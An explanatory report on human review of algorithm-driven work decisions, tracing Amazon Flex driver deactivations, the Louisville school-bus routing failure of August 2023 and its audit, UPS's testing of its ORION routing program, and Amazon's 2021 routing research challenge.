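# Human review of computer-generated routes and disciplinary actions

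## The chain from route to dismissal, and the points where a person can check it

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, rate or discipline workers. In parcel delivery, software can pick a driver's stops and their order, record how each one went, turn the records into a rating, and close the driver's account if the rating drops too far. People may check this process at different points, or not at all. A dispatcher may look over a route before the driver gets it, a manager may read the file before a dismissal goes out, or a support worker may open it three weeks later because the driver complained. How much protection a worker has against a mistake depends on when the check happens and what the checker can see at that point.

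Amazon Flex includes nearly the whole chain from route to dismissal. Amazon started the delivery service in 2015. Its drivers are contractors who use their own cars and sign up for shifts, called blocks, through a phone app. Bloomberg's *Fired by Bot at Amazon* (June 2021) described what happened to one of them.

Stephen Normandin, a 63-year-old Army veteran, had delivered for Flex in Phoenix for almost four years, with ratings good enough that Amazon asked whether he would like to train other drivers. In August 2020 Amazon began giving him pre-dawn deliveries at apartment complexes whose gates were still locked. Flex drivers are told to leave parcels at the main office when a gate is locked, but the offices were shut too. He could not reach the customers by phone, and neither could driver support. Around the same time he could not open an Amazon parcel locker at an apartment complex, and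 after half an hour on the phone support told him to take the packages back to the station. His rating fell sharply. He says support promised to fix it, but it took six weeks to recover. On 2 October he got up at 3 a.m., could not log in, and found an automated email saying that his standing had "dropped below an acceptable level" and that Amazon was ending his contract.

Most of this is Normandin's own account. He asked Amazon for the specific grounds and never got them, so an outsider cannot tell which deliveries lowered his standing below the cutoff. The deliveries involving the gates and the locker are the most likely ones, but that is an inference.

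### From the route to the email

Pinto (2025), in *Delivering Precarity*, a brief for the National Employment Law Project, a US group that campaigns for workers' rights, lists what Amazon's software does at each stage of a Flex driver's work. The brief is advocacy and reads like it. A good part of the operational detail, though, comes from Amazon's own documents and from data that Worker Info Exchange, a British data-rights group, obtained on drivers' behalf. Put next to Normandin's case, the chain looks like this:

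| Step | How Flex does it | Normandin, August to October 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan the route | A program called CONDOR groups the parcels and sets the stops and the time allowed | The plan put gated complexes before dawn |
| Assign it | The app offers a block; the driver receives the route at the station | He set out with the route he received |
| Monitor the work | The app logs, among other things, login times and the seconds a car stands at each address | The clock ran while he phoned customers and support |
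| Flag a failure | Software records late and missing deliveries | The locker parcels went back to the station |
| Score the worker | Software combines several measures into a "standing" | His rating crashed and took six weeks to recover |
| Impose a sanction | Standing and other data feed the decision to deactivate | The email of 2 October |
| Hear an appeal | The driver writes to support within ten days | Amazon refused on 28 October |

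In this section, the planned route is the ordered list of stops that the software computes, before a driver changes anything. A flag is a software-generated record that a worker may have broken a rule or missed a target. Deactivation means closing or suspending a worker's account on a platform, which ends or interrupts their work there.

A driver's standing has four levels: Fantastic, Great, Fair and At Risk. According to Pinto, it depends on five measures: whether the driver arrives within five minutes of the start of the block, whether he gives at least 45 minutes' notice if he cancels, what share of the parcels he delivers, whether parcels with a deadline arrive on time, and whether customers receive their parcels. Each measure can suffer for reasons outside the driver's control, such as a queue at the station, heavy traffic, a customer who is out or a parcel stolen from the porch. Drivers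 do not know how Amazon weights the five measures or when the weights change.

The outcome can be unfair even when every measure is accurate. Normandin's parcel for the locked complex did stay undelivered that morning, so the record is correct. It is still a false flag, which is a flag for something that did not happen or was not the worker's fault. The plan was at fault because it sent him to a closed building. A delivery record shows what happened to the parcel and when, but the reason, if anyone wrote it down, is probably in the notes of a support call. The score therefore counts a planning error as the driver's failure.

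A manager who reviews the dismissal by rereading the delivery record will therefore find nothing wrong. Corroboration would help, meaning that the manager checks a flag against the data behind it or other evidence before acting on it. For Normandin, that would have meant looking up the gates' opening hours, the locker's fault history, or his calls to Amazon's support line.

The faulty plan also keeps causing failures. Bloomberg describes locked gates before dawn as a common complaint among Flex drivers, so the next driver at the same address at the same hour may well have received the same mark. If each failure only lowers a driver's rating, the people who run route planning may not hear of the problem for some time. Something similar happened in the early days of Flex, when the designers allowed too little time for drivers to reach the station because they had not expected people eager for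 work to accept blocks from too far away. According to a person familiar with the matter, the fix came only after ratings had plunged across the workforce. Former employees also told Bloomberg that the engineers had worked hard to make the system fair and to allow for traffic jams and trouble getting into apartment buildings, which the software cannot detect. There is no reason to doubt them, but allowing for such obstacles in general did not enable the software to detect that this gate was locked.

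### Where a person can stand

Review before effect means that a person examines the output, and can stop it, before it reaches or binds the worker. For routes, that person might be a planner at the station who knows the complex and moves its stops to after the gates open. The planner would have to check every route every day, including those with nothing wrong. Sanctions are far fewer, and each has much more serious consequences, so if a company can make only one check before effect, the dismissal looks like the better place for it. But by then the bad route will already have damaged the score.

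Review after effect means that a person examines the decision once it is in force, usually because the worker appeals. The worker bears the cost of the wait. A Flex driver, for example, earned nothing from Flex while an appeal was pending. Such review also covers only the mistakes that somebody contests. Ryan Cope, a driver near Denver whom Amazon deactivated in 2019, told Bloomberg that he had not bothered to argue.

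Large operations tend to rely on review by exception, where a person sees only the cases that a rule or confidence score selects. Flex drivers deliver about 95% of packages on time and without trouble, a person familiar with the programme told Bloomberg, and software searches the other 5% for problematic patterns. Any human review comes after that search. This saves reviewers' time, but they don't see the cases the rule fails to select. A route with a dawn stop at a gated complex looks like any other until the delivery fails, and then the driver is flagged for review instead of the route.

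In a sample audit, an auditor checks a set of past decisions, whether or not anyone complained about them, to find out how many were wrong. This does little for the drivers concerned unless the auditor can reopen their cases, but it is a good way to find design faults. Checking a few dozen late arrivals against where the drivers were when they accepted their blocks might have exposed the short arrival window before everybody's ratings fell.

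An override is a person's departure from the software's output, as when a driver departs from a route or a manager from a sanction. The driver is often the only person who can see a problem on the route, such as a locked gate. It is not entirely clear how free Flex drivers are to act on what they see. In its guidance for British drivers, *Suggestions to optimise your delivery route* (2026), Amazon lets them change how the app groups delivery locations and tells them to speak to a station associate if a route does not match the block they accepted. It also warns that turning down a route may affect their eligibility for the programme. The data that Worker Info Exchange obtained include an "adherence factor" for how closely the driver followed the route, which Amazon describes as optional. Pinto does not report a penalty for low adherence, but a driver who knows that Amazon measures it, and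 does not know what goes into deactivation decisions, has a reason to follow the route.

At each checkpoint, it matters whether the reviewer decides or only confirms. A reviewer who decides can see evidence beyond the software's summary, has time to read it and the authority to refuse, and is accountable for the result. One who only confirms has just a recommendation and a button to approve it. In *When Algorithms Fire Humans*, a post on the labour-law blog OnLabor, Bajgiran argues for the stronger role. Reviewers should "look behind" the data, ask whether it is tainted by bias and whether the cause was outside the worker's control, and remain legally accountable for the termination along with the company.

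A manager who approves every dismissal the software proposes may be working with very good software, or may be showing automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The approval rate is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, someone would have to investigate a batch of approved cases afresh.

### Ratings, support and appeals at Flex

A Flex driver who ran into trouble had two chances to reach a person, first through the support line while the problem was happening and then through an appeal after deactivation.

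The support line could give drivers instructions, as it did to Normandin at the locker, but it probably could not correct a rating. According to Pinto, drivers consistently report that explaining the circumstances to support does not restore their standing. She thinks automated systems largely determine what the call-centre workers can answer. A former employee of one support centre told Bloomberg that Amazon had dozens of part-time seasonal workers with little training handling issues for millions of drivers.

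Neddra Lira, a school-bus driver in Texas, estimates that she delivered about 8,000 packages for Flex, mostly with a "great" rating. Once she found a nail in her tyre, and Amazon asked her to bring the packages back to the station. She did and explained why, but her rating dropped from "great" to "at risk" for abandoning the route and took several weeks to recover. On 1 October Amazon emailed her that her standing was great and that she was one of its best delivery partners. On 2 October it emailed her that she had violated the terms of service and could no longer use the app. A driver with a good score can therefore lose the account on grounds that the score does not show, and a person who monitors only the scores would have no warning.

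Both drivers had ten days to appeal by email. Normandin appealed and got a reply the next day thanking him for the context. He sent more information and received the identical reply under a different name, with a promise of an answer within six days. On the seventh day, Amazon apologized for the delay. On 19 October he wrote again, copying in Jeff Bezos, then the chief executive, and asked for the details behind the decision. Amazon refused his appeal on 28 October, 26 days after the dismissal. The refusal did not address the gates or the locker. It said Amazon understood that drivers have difficult days and had "already taken this into account". Lira's refusal came the same day, signed with the same name, "SYAM", and she never learned which term she had broken.

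People familiar with the process told Bloomberg that a machine most likely wrote the first few replies in such exchanges, even those signed with a name. When managers did get involved, they typically reviewed the case hastily, if at all, because they had their own performance targets to meet. Bloomberg's reporting describes people who were present but had no time and little incentive to look, so it does not quite support Bajgiran's stronger claim that drivers appeal to a bot, with no human on the platform to hear them.

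A driver whose appeal failed could go to arbitration for $200, but few did, because drivers thought it a waste of time and money. The 2019 and 2021 terms of service, which *Miller v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2021) reproduces, send disputes, including those over termination, to final and binding arbitration instead of court. The clause does not always hold, since the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington declined to compel arbitration in that case.

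Former managers told Bloomberg that Amazon knew handing the work to machines would lead to mistakes and bad headlines, but judged it cheaper to trust the algorithms than to pay people to investigate mistaken firings, so long as it could easily replace the drivers. A former engineer who had helped design the system recalled that executives assumed there would be some failure and discussed how much to accept. Amazon's judgment depends on drivers being so easy to replace that losing a good one costs the company almost nothing, in which case the driver bears nearly all of the loss.

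Amazon spokeswoman Kate Kudrna told Bloomberg that the complaints were anecdotal and did not represent the experience of the vast majority of drivers, and that the company investigates all appeals. An Amazon spokesperson told The Batch, for *When Algorithms Manage Humans*, a newsletter item about the Bloomberg story, that human managers review the drivers whom the system flags for poor performance and that no algorithm makes the final decision to terminate.

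She has a point about the anecdotes. Bloomberg interviewed 15 drivers, four of whom said Amazon had wrongly dismissed them, which is not enough to derive an error rate. But the former managers and engineers described how the system worked in general, though most spoke anonymously. The statement to The Batch doesn't strictly contradict them, because a manager who spends a minute on a flagged driver and approves the termination has reviewed the case and, formally, made the final decision. To distinguish the two accounts, we would need to know how long managers took, what information they had besides the rating, and how many proposed terminations they rejected. Amazon's replies, as the two outlets reported them, include none of this. On the available evidence, people most likely did review the terminations but mostly approved what the system proposed.

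### The deactivation policy since January 2025

Under a policy that took effect on 1 January 2025, Amazon may deactivate a driver for any material violation of the terms of service or its other policies, or for failing to comply with any of its standards on safety, reliability, delivery quality and customer service (Amazon, 2025). The policy then lists nineteen expectations, including that drivers must arrive on time, deliver on time, physically attempt each delivery, choose the correct code in the app for every attempt, and complete deliveries to the satisfaction of both the customer and Amazon.

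One of the nineteen, which applies directly to locked gates, requires drivers to notify Amazon immediately of any circumstance that impairs their ability to deliver in a safe and reasonable manner. Normandin did roughly that in 2020. The policy has no provision that such a notice cancels the flag or even makes it count for less. It also sets no thresholds, so a driver cannot work out how many late parcels amount to a violation. It does not specify who makes the decision, whether a person reviews it beforehand, what evidence the driver gets to see, or how to appeal. Amazon told The Batch that managers check every flagged driver, but the policy does not commit the company to doing so.

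The ratings still have four levels. In guidance that Amazon (2024) last updated in May 2026, a driver's standing also depends on returns, customer service and compliance with the terms of service, and drivers must accurately mark why a package was undeliverable. An accurate code is the piece of data that could show whether the building was closed or the driver never tried. Amazon does not explain in the guidance whether a failed delivery with a good reason counts for less.

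Local law gives drivers in some places more protection than Amazon's general policy does. On its page *Colorado’s Protections for Delivery Network Company Drivers Act (PDNCD)*, Amazon promises written notice with the reason for a deactivation and 30 days to appeal. The review still happens after the deactivation takes effect, but Amazon has 14 days to respond to an appeal, and it restores access within 72 hours if it finds that there was no violation or that the driver has corrected it.

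Seattle's rules apply earlier in the chain. Under the City of Seattle's *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights (ABWDR) Ordinance*, a company must give 14 days' notice before a deactivation, except for egregious misconduct or where the law requires immediate action, and provide the specific incidents and all the records it relied on. Someone can then correct a false flag while the driver is still working. A separate Seattle ordinance, on minimum pay, applies at the point where a driver might be flagged. According to Amazon's *Seattle’s App-Based Worker Minimum Payment Ordinance (ABWMP)*, a driver may under certain conditions cancel an accepted block "with cause" and without penalty. Amazon's listed causes include an unforeseen obstacle, such as failing to reach a customer who must be present for the delivery. The driver files the request in the app or through support, and Amazon reviews it.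 A driver who cancels and does not deliver gets no pay for the block.

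## How routes are computed and tested before drivers receive them

Route-planning software needs the stops, the travel time between every pair of them, the time the vehicle spends at each one, any time windows, and an objective. A time window is the period in which the driver must arrive, such as the 15 minutes before a school bell. The objective is what the software tries to minimize, usually total time, distance, cost or the number of vehicles. The software uses these inputs to work out which vehicle serves which stops and in what order.

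Choosing the order of stops is the harder part. There are about 2.4 billion billion ways to arrange 20 stops, and a typical driver for the American parcel carrier UPS makes 140 to 160. Practical programs therefore use a heuristic, a search method that quickly finds a good route but cannot guarantee the best one. The program starts with a workable order, moves a stop or reverses a stretch of the route, and usually keeps the change if the total cost falls. It repeats this until it finds no more improvements or runs out of time.

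*UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017) explains that UPS's program minimizes the sum of the driver's time and mileage, any time spent waiting for a time window to open, a penalty for each late arrival, and a penalty for serving a customer much earlier or later in the sequence than usual. The program penalizes lateness but doesn't forbid it, so it can return a route with a late stop if the alternatives have higher totals. A planner has to check the arrival times to know whether a route meets its deadlines.

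The duration of a route is the travel time plus the time at stops. For a vehicle that leaves the depot (0), visits stops 1 to n and comes back:

T = (t₀₁ + t₁₂ + … + tₙ₀) + (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

Here t is the driving time between one stop and the next, and s is the time the vehicle stands at a stop. Any waiting time is added to these. The driving times come from map data. The stop times may be carefully measured, or they may be one person's estimate applied to every stop.

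Optimization tends to make a low time estimate more harmful. If the software is set to use few buses and assumes stops take half as long as they really do, it will fit more stops into each run, removing the spare minutes that might have absorbed the error.

The software lacks other information unless a person enters it. A map shows a street but not that a gate on it stays locked until morning, as Stephen Normandin found in Phoenix. A child in a wheelchair takes much longer to board a bus than one who walks up the steps. UPS drivers knew to avoid schools at dismissal time. A planner can enter such facts as a time window, a longer stop time or a penalty on a street, but only after someone reports them.

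### Half a minute at every stop

If a planner allows 30 seconds at each of a bus's 20 stops but the children need 60, the bus reaches the school 10 minutes late. American school buses often go straight out again for a second school with a later bell, and then a third. If each run has 20 stops with the same 30-second shortfall, and there is no spare time between runs, the bus finishes the second run 20 minutes late and the third 30 minutes late.

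Scheduling buses to arrive before the bell hides part of this delay. If each bus is scheduled to arrive 15 minutes early, children still reach the first school on time, but they reach the second 5 minutes after the bell and the third 15 minutes after. If the margin is only 5 minutes, they reach the three schools 5, 15 and 25 minutes late. A test that covered only the first run of the morning could therefore pass a plan that gets children to the third school much too late.

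### Louisville, August 2023

Jefferson County Public Schools (JCPS), the district that includes Louisville, Kentucky, opened its school year on 9 August 2023 with routes planned from similar numbers. It had about 96,000 students and a shortage of bus drivers, with fewer than 600, down from more than 900 a few years earlier. The year before, some drivers had made double and triple runs, and thousands of children had missed lessons. In 2021 the district hired AlphaRoute, a Massachusetts company, without competitive bidding, to plan school start times and bus routes that would need fewer drivers. By August 2023 it had paid the company $858,167.

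The new routes arrived together with two other changes. Families had new choices of school, and the district replaced two main start times with three main ones and six minor ones. The school board later commissioned an audit from Prismatic Services, a consulting firm. Prismatic Services' *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities* reproduces the spreadsheet in which AlphaRoute asked for the district's settings, a JCPS employee answered, and AlphaRoute then noted other values:

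| Setting | JCPS's answer | AlphaRoute's later note |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per stop | "60?" | 30 |
| Extra seconds per student | "10?" | 5 |
| Minutes at a school before the next run | "probably 5-10" | 5 |
| Minutes before the bell that buses must arrive | "15-20?" | 5 |
| Longest ride | 60 minutes "used to be target", since extended | 70 minutes, or 90 for magnet schools |

Magnet schools are specialized schools that take students from across the district. AlphaRoute told WHAS11, a Louisville television station, that the district had directed it to make the changes. Prismatic thinks the question marks probably mean the employee did not know what figures the district was using. Someone could have measured the figures in the first two rows by riding the previous year's buses with a stopwatch for a few mornings.

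Other inputs were missing or ambiguous. AlphaRoute's spreadsheet had no question about wheelchair loading. The district supplied a list of students eligible for the bus rather than counts of those who rode it. Louisville Public Media's *Audit reveals JCPS botched transportation rollout* reports that staff told the public 67,000 students took the bus, while the number in state data was around 50,000. The district's answers let buses arrive up to 40 minutes before the first bell or after dismissal, or up to an hour in some scenarios. Some staff believed they had told AlphaRoute to use the 40 minutes only in exceptional cases, but the final plan used it widely. Bus 1332, for example, had to deliver children to three schools that all started at 7:40. On the morning Prismatic's staff watched, it left the first school at 6:50 after dropping children off.

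The transportation department, whose coordinators normally drew up the routes, was the most likely to notice such things, but JCPS largely kept it out of the planning. The transportation director asked to join months before the opening, and the district refused. The chief operations officer at the time told Prismatic that he was not allowed to invite the director to planning meetings with the superintendent. Staff explained that the director was fairly new and had other problems to deal with, and some thought his specialists lacked experience or would not be objective. The head of the district's mapping office and a retired chief of staff dealt with AlphaRoute instead.

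In January 2023 AlphaRoute sent the head of the mapping office and the chief operations officer a list of proposed start times and charts of how many buses would be on the road throughout the day. The message described a solution with about 570 buses, "longer walking distances" and "longer time on bus for students". It did not include the length of each bus's full route, so nobody at JCPS could judge from it whether one driver could complete each route.

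In a normal year the coordinators started on the middle and high school routes in mid-April and had all routes ready for review by about 1 July. Drivers then practised for three days in early August, with two more days available if needed. In 2023 AlphaRoute delivered routes on 10 July and, by Prismatic's account, a final version on about 17 July, 23 days before school opened. An AlphaRoute representative told the auditors that even the final version was meant to be only about 80% complete. JCPS staff said they had no time to check every run.

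Drivers got no more practice time than usual, although the new routes were much harder. A route sheet normally had about 12 pages, and the new ones had more than 30. They lacked directions from the bus yard to the first stop, which mattered to drivers sent to parts of the county they did not know. Some routes had drivers turn around in the middle of a street, and some took buses across the river into Indiana and back.

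### The warnings and the first day

Many people looked at the routes before they took effect. The coordinators found problems as soon as they could open the plan in mid-July. In Prismatic's later survey, 77% of principals recalled having "many concerns" when they first saw their school's routes, and 101 principals said they had told someone, most often an assistant superintendent or their immediate supervisor. Several days before schools opened, JCPS leaders had a document, the "blue and white report", listing more than 70 schools where they expected buses to run 20 to 30 minutes late.

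Drivers had also complained. "Our bus drivers told us that the routes were too far and too hard," the superintendent, Marty Pollio, admitted the following week in Louisville Public Media's *JCPS officials working to fix bus fiasco as students return to school*. He said the district should have acted on their warnings. The drivers had more or less reviewed the routes, and they were right, but they could not stop the release. The people who could stop it went ahead despite having a written forecast of late buses at more than 70 schools.

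Postponing would also have caused problems, because the old routes needed more drivers than the district had and families had already chosen schools based on the new plan. The district went ahead, but later faced most of those problems anyway.

*Kentucky school district's bus route meltdown draws public outrage, calls for change* (Schreiner, Lovan and Loller, 2023) describes one family's day. Beau Kilpatrick's daughters, in the first and third grades, waited for an 8:38 bus that never came, so he drove them to school. In the afternoon their bus was almost two hours late. They got home at 9:15 p.m., hungry and frightened, and the younger one had wet herself. According to WDRB, a local station, some students did not get home until nearly 10 p.m.

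GPS records show that 68% of the morning arrivals with data came after the bell. The share was 45% at schools that started at 7:40, 74% at 8:40 and 82% at 9:40, which is roughly what one would expect if buses carried their delays from one run into the next. The figures are imperfect because the district had not set up the system's location boundaries properly and 225 arrivals have no data, but Prismatic Services thinks false readings are unlikely to explain all the late buses.

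The district cancelled classes starting on Thursday. Elementary and middle school students returned on 18 August, after missing six school days, and high school students on 21 August, after missing seven. Under the plan, district buses drove 45% more miles in December 2023 than in December 2022, over the same number of school days, although part of the increase may come from additional students whom the district let stay at their old schools.

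### The dispute over 5,000 stops

Within a week, AlphaRoute denied using AI and offered an explanation (WHAS11, *AlphaRoute, the consulting company JCPS used, says it did not use AI*). It said that after it delivered its routes, the district added about 5,000 stops, half in the morning and half in the afternoon, and often failed to adjust the times to make room for them. Pollio at first gave much the same reason and declined to blame the company.

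Prismatic's 248-page audit, published on 25 March 2024, concluded that at least some of the added stops corrected omissions in AlphaRoute's plan. The auditors found that the plan had mostly left out two schools, Byck Elementary and W.E.B. DuBois Academy, and about 1,500 students who were staying at their old schools under the new rules. It also lacked daycare stops, stops for special education students at five schools, and a morning or afternoon stop for many other children.

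AlphaRoute's chief executive, John Hanlon, called the finding about the two schools "100% untrue" in an interview with Louisville Public Media. He said the company had built complete routes for every school, and that fewer than 100 students lacked a stop in one direction. He also disputed the dates, saying that AlphaRoute had handed over a final package in May, and that the district then asked for a new solution and did not send the data for it until mid-June. A 13 June email from the district's mapping manager does have the subject line "Data for Alpha Route Final Scenario".

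The company repeated its case in a 16-page response to the school board and accused the auditors of a conflict of interest because Prismatic also advises districts on bus routing. Prismatic's founder, Tatia Prieto, said in Louisville Public Media's *JCPS busing contractor disputes audit findings in report sent to school board* (2024) that the firm was not a competitor. She also said the May files were incomplete and that AlphaRoute had shared them so staff could look at stop locations, "not to evaluate the routes overall".

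The number of missing stops is hard to determine from outside. Prismatic's estimates for the various repairs add up to 5,018, almost exactly the number of stops added. That total includes 3,000 stops for the 1,500 students, which assumes that each needed one stop in the morning and another in the afternoon. The 3,000 figure is probably too high because children usually share stops. Neither AlphaRoute nor JCPS could tell the auditors how many stops staff had added for each reason.

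A rough calculation suggests that the argument over the stops leaves out about half of the problem. AlphaRoute's plan had 33,363 stops for 567 buses, or around 29 per bus each morning. If a stop took 60 seconds instead of 30, the average bus would finish its morning about 15 minutes late even without added stops. If each of the four or five stops added per bus took a minute, plus two minutes of extra driving (a guess), they would add about 13 minutes more. Real buses would have varied widely around these averages, and nobody has shown that 60 seconds was the right figure. But both mistakes seem large enough to matter, and both could easily affect the same bus.

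The reason the stops were needed is disputed, but nobody reliably recalculated the routes after adding them. Coordinators worked largely by hand and might look up the extra minutes in Google Maps or Waze, which is reasonable for a few routes but not for thousands of stops. They had one training session on AlphaRoute's software, in the week after 4 July. Most buses now had different runs in the morning and the afternoon, often under different bus yards. So a coordinator who added a child's morning stop had no easy way to find out who was responsible for taking the child home.

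JCPS agreed with 16 of the 17 recommendations in a 20-page reply but objected to much of what Prieto had told the board in person, according to Louisville Public Media's *Pollio, top JCPS staff send board a formal response to transportation audit* (2024). For 2024–25, the district assigned routing to an in-house team of six. According to a list published by WDRB, schools could no longer add stops themselves, drivers would get a longer dry run, and routing would pause late in the summer so that the district started the year with one settled plan. The board also ended most bus service to magnet schools. That made routing considerably easier, so a smoother start the following August would not by itself prove that the new checks worked.

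### How UPS tested ORION

UPS's first attempt at computed routes also failed, but during trials in a car carrying no parcels. The program, ORION (On Road Integrated Optimization and Navigation), sequences the day's stops for UPS's 55,000 American drivers. In the early trials, a team loaded the stops from an actual route into a tablet, used the program to order them, and drove the resulting route, pausing to simulate each delivery. After several months, the team concluded that drivers could not use the routes. UPS halted the tests and gave the developers 12 months to prove the idea or close the project.

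Holland and colleagues acknowledge several faults in the program. It scheduled business deliveries for late in the day, when drivers were supposed to be collecting parcels from the same businesses. Its routes changed from day to day and didn't account for how workers had loaded the van, so drivers would have lost time hunting for packages. The maps put some customers in the wrong place. UPS also discovered that it had few written rules for what makes a good route, even after a century of deliveries.

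The team went back to a single route in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, and spent months building versions of it by hand. This work gave them the idea of keeping each customer near the usual place in the sequence. They also added penalties for left turns and for zigzagging across busy streets. In October 2007 they took the vice president of industrial engineering on a simulated ride. Halfway through, he stopped it to ask whether UPS had been telling its drivers to do the wrong thing all these years.

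In 2008 the developers tested the system on a whole delivery centre in York, Pennsylvania, with about 20 drivers, because some routes can improve at the expense of their neighbours and a test on selected routes would miss that. Overall results did not improve until additional staff had corrected UPS's own data and the maps, simulated the routes and trained the drivers. UPS repeated the test at two more centres in 2009 and then at eight others, this time with a team from varied operational backgrounds, to see whether people who were not planning experts could do the preparation.

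That preparation was slow. UPS bought a commercial map and corrected it with GPS readings from its vans and the drivers' handheld devices. The team first estimated that preparing one route would take 17 person-days and got this down to six, which still comes to about 330,000 person-days for 55,000 routes. A centre could not start until it had up-to-date measurements of how long the work takes and its managers had validated the customary routes. The deployment team had to stay until the centre had shown a set level of improvement for at least two weeks. Each driver took two simulated rides in the van before using the system. The number of drivers on the system rose from 21 in 2008 to 268 in 2010 and did not pass 10,000 until 2014.

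UPS puts the project's cost at $295 million and its savings up to December 2015 at $320 million. At full deployment, the company expected to save $300 million to $400 million a year and drive 100 million fewer miles. All five authors worked for UPS and based the article on the company's entry for an industry prize. A UPS finance group with no stake in the project verified the benefits, which is stronger evidence than the developers' own claims but weaker than an outside audit. The article's account of the failures is easier to trust because UPS had little to gain from inventing them.

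UPS does not, however, have a person examine each finished route. It relies on the earlier tests for the sequence of stops. ORION recomputes a van's route every minute while workers load it, and the driver leaves as soon as the loading is done. One idle minute per driver per day would cost the company $15 million a year. Local planners watch how many hours of work each van has and move parcels if the load looks wrong. They can also add a safety margin before deadlines on roads with bad traffic.

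Under the older paper system, UPS taught drivers to adjust the customary route using their own judgment. With ORION, in the article's words, drivers take their simulated rides "before they are required to follow the optimized routes". Holland and colleagues concede that the program misses things a human would easily notice and that some drivers can do better than it does, but they don't mention drivers being allowed to override it. They do describe a button that staff in the field can use to send a puzzling route and its data to the specialists. This may well improve later routes, but it doesn't change the one the driver has to finish that day.

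The comparison with Louisville is slightly unfair because UPS had close to ten years and could keep its old routes running throughout the tests. It also changed one thing at a time, working on the order of stops without changing how parcels were assigned to vans. But the school district had the advantage that a single trial can protect a whole term, since a school bus follows much the same route for months, while ORION's routes last a day.

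### What a check before release consists of

The easiest check is a feasibility test, which a planner can run on a computer once the plan is complete. It checks whether every child or parcel is on a route, whether every child who goes out in the morning also has a way home, whether any vehicle carries too many, and whether each vehicle meets its deadlines using measured stop times rather than hoped-for ones. Repeating the test with worse numbers, such as 60 seconds a stop instead of 30, shows how soon the plan fails. In Louisville, such a test would have produced a list in July of the children without stops, whether there were 100 of them or 1,500. Planners also have to rerun the test after every batch of changes, because the earlier results may not hold for the new plan.

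A trial run finds problems that the data do not show, such as a street where a bus cannot turn. The driver needs to use the actual vehicle at the scheduled hour, wait at each stop for as long as boarding takes, and complete all the morning's runs in order. An empty bus that only slows down at each stop will finish early and make the schedule look more workable than it is. A trial in early August also misses school-morning traffic, so the schedule needs extra time for it.

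Comparing planned times with past times catches errors that look plausible on a screen. If buses took 50 minutes to collect children from a neighbourhood last year and the new plan allows 35, somebody should have to explain the difference. An entirely new route has no past total, but the planner can still compare its parts, such as the average speed on a given road or the seconds per stop. JCPS did not regularly count riders across the district, though Prismatic Services thinks the coordinators probably had counts for their own buses or could have asked drivers for them.

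The last part is sign-off by people who know the roads. In Louisville, the coordinators saw that some neighbouring schools should have shared a start time, so that one set of buses could serve both, and that others should not have, because their buses would block each other in traffic. This knowledge is most useful before start times are set, but the school board had approved them in March, more than three months before the coordinators saw the routes. Sign-off also needs a rule for what happens if the reviewers refuse. For example, a district could decide in advance not to release a plan with more than a certain number of late arrivals, and keep a reduced version of the old routes ready as a backup.

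A parcel company that computes new routes every morning cannot do all this for each one. It can do it for the maps, stop times and rules, as UPS did, and then have a planner check the few routes that break a limit before drivers receive them. It would be sensible to start with routes that include an address where the last three deliveries before dawn failed.

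## Drivers who change the route they are given

After the van leaves the station, the driver is the last person who can correct the planned route. Drivers can visit the stops in a different order, skip a stop and come back later, or return a parcel to the station. Whether a change improves on the plan depends largely on why the driver makes it.

Drivers sometimes have good reasons to change a route. Amazon and MIT's *Amazon Last Mile Routing* (2021), a set of slides for a research competition, lists things that experienced drivers take into account, such as how traffic changes during the day, where they can park safely, and when customers are likely to be in. For example, a driver might put off a delivery to an office until it opens. But a driver may also go to the nearest stop just because it is near, or repeat last week's sequence out of habit, and finish later as a result. Both kinds of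 change appear in the delivery record as a stop visited out of turn.

### Amazon's routing challenge

In 2021 Amazon ran the Last Mile Routing Research Challenge with scientific support from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Amazon said in its announcement that drivers frequently deviate from the routes its software computes, because they know things about roads, traffic and parking that the models leave out. It therefore asked teams to predict the order in which experienced drivers had visited their stops, rather than to find the quickest routes.

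Merchán, Arora and colleagues (2022), in *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge*, describe 9,184 routes that Amazon released, which its drivers had completed in 2018 around Seattle, Los Angeles, Austin, Chicago and Boston. Teams trained their programs on 6,112 of the routes, and the organizers used the other 3,072 for scoring. The average training route had 148 stops and about 239 packages, and took eight hours. Amazon graded 2,718 of the training routes as high quality, 3,292 as medium and 102 as low. The scoring set contained only high-quality routes.

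The score multiplies two measures of how far a predicted order is from the driver's. Shao and Cheng (2023), in *Preference-Aware Delivery Planning for Last-Mile Logistics*, set out the formula. The part called sequence deviation is:

SD = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ (|aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁| − 1)

Here n is the number of stops, and aᵢ is the position in the driver's order of the i-th predicted stop. If the driver went A, B, C, D, E and a team predicts A, C, B, D, E, the predicted stops have positions 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5 in the driver's order. Consecutive positions differ by 2, 1, 2 and 1. Subtracting 1 from each difference and adding the results gives 2, and multiplying by 2/20 gives a deviation of 0.2.

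The other measure is roughly the average travel time per edit needed to turn the predicted order into the driver's, so a perfect prediction scores 0. Confusing a house with one across town raises the score much more than confusing it with its neighbour.

According to MIT News' *Last-mile routing research challenge awards $175,000 to three winning teams*, 229 teams formed and 45 submissions reached the final phase. The winners, Cook, Held and Helsgaun (2022), in *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing*, report that they scored 0.0248, ahead of 0.0353 and 0.0391 for the next two teams. They also scored some simpler methods on 1,107 high-quality training routes without failed deliveries, which gives a sense of the scale:

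| Order of stops | Average travel time | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | not given | 0.915 |
| Quickest possible | 181 minutes | 0.070 |
| Quickest, finishing each zone before the next | 187 minutes | 0.049 |
| As driven | 204 minutes | 0 |

The zones are small planning areas that Amazon draws up, with about seven stops each. When the team gave its program the drivers' own order of zones and let it find a quick way through them, the score fell to about 0.005. So, at least by this measure, the drivers' routes differed from the quickest ones mostly in the order of the zones. Wu, Song and colleagues (2022) came to a similar view in *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge*, using a program that instead learned which zones tend to follow which. It scored 0.0374.

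### The planned routes that Amazon did not release

The data cannot show whether the 23 extra minutes came from drivers changing their routes. Amazon released the order in which drivers visited the stops but not the order its software had proposed, so an outsider cannot tell which drivers changed anything. Some of the extra time may already have been in the plan, for example because the planners took account of how workers load the vans. The travel times are also averages of past trips, so the 204 minutes is an estimate, not the time the drivers spent on the road that day.

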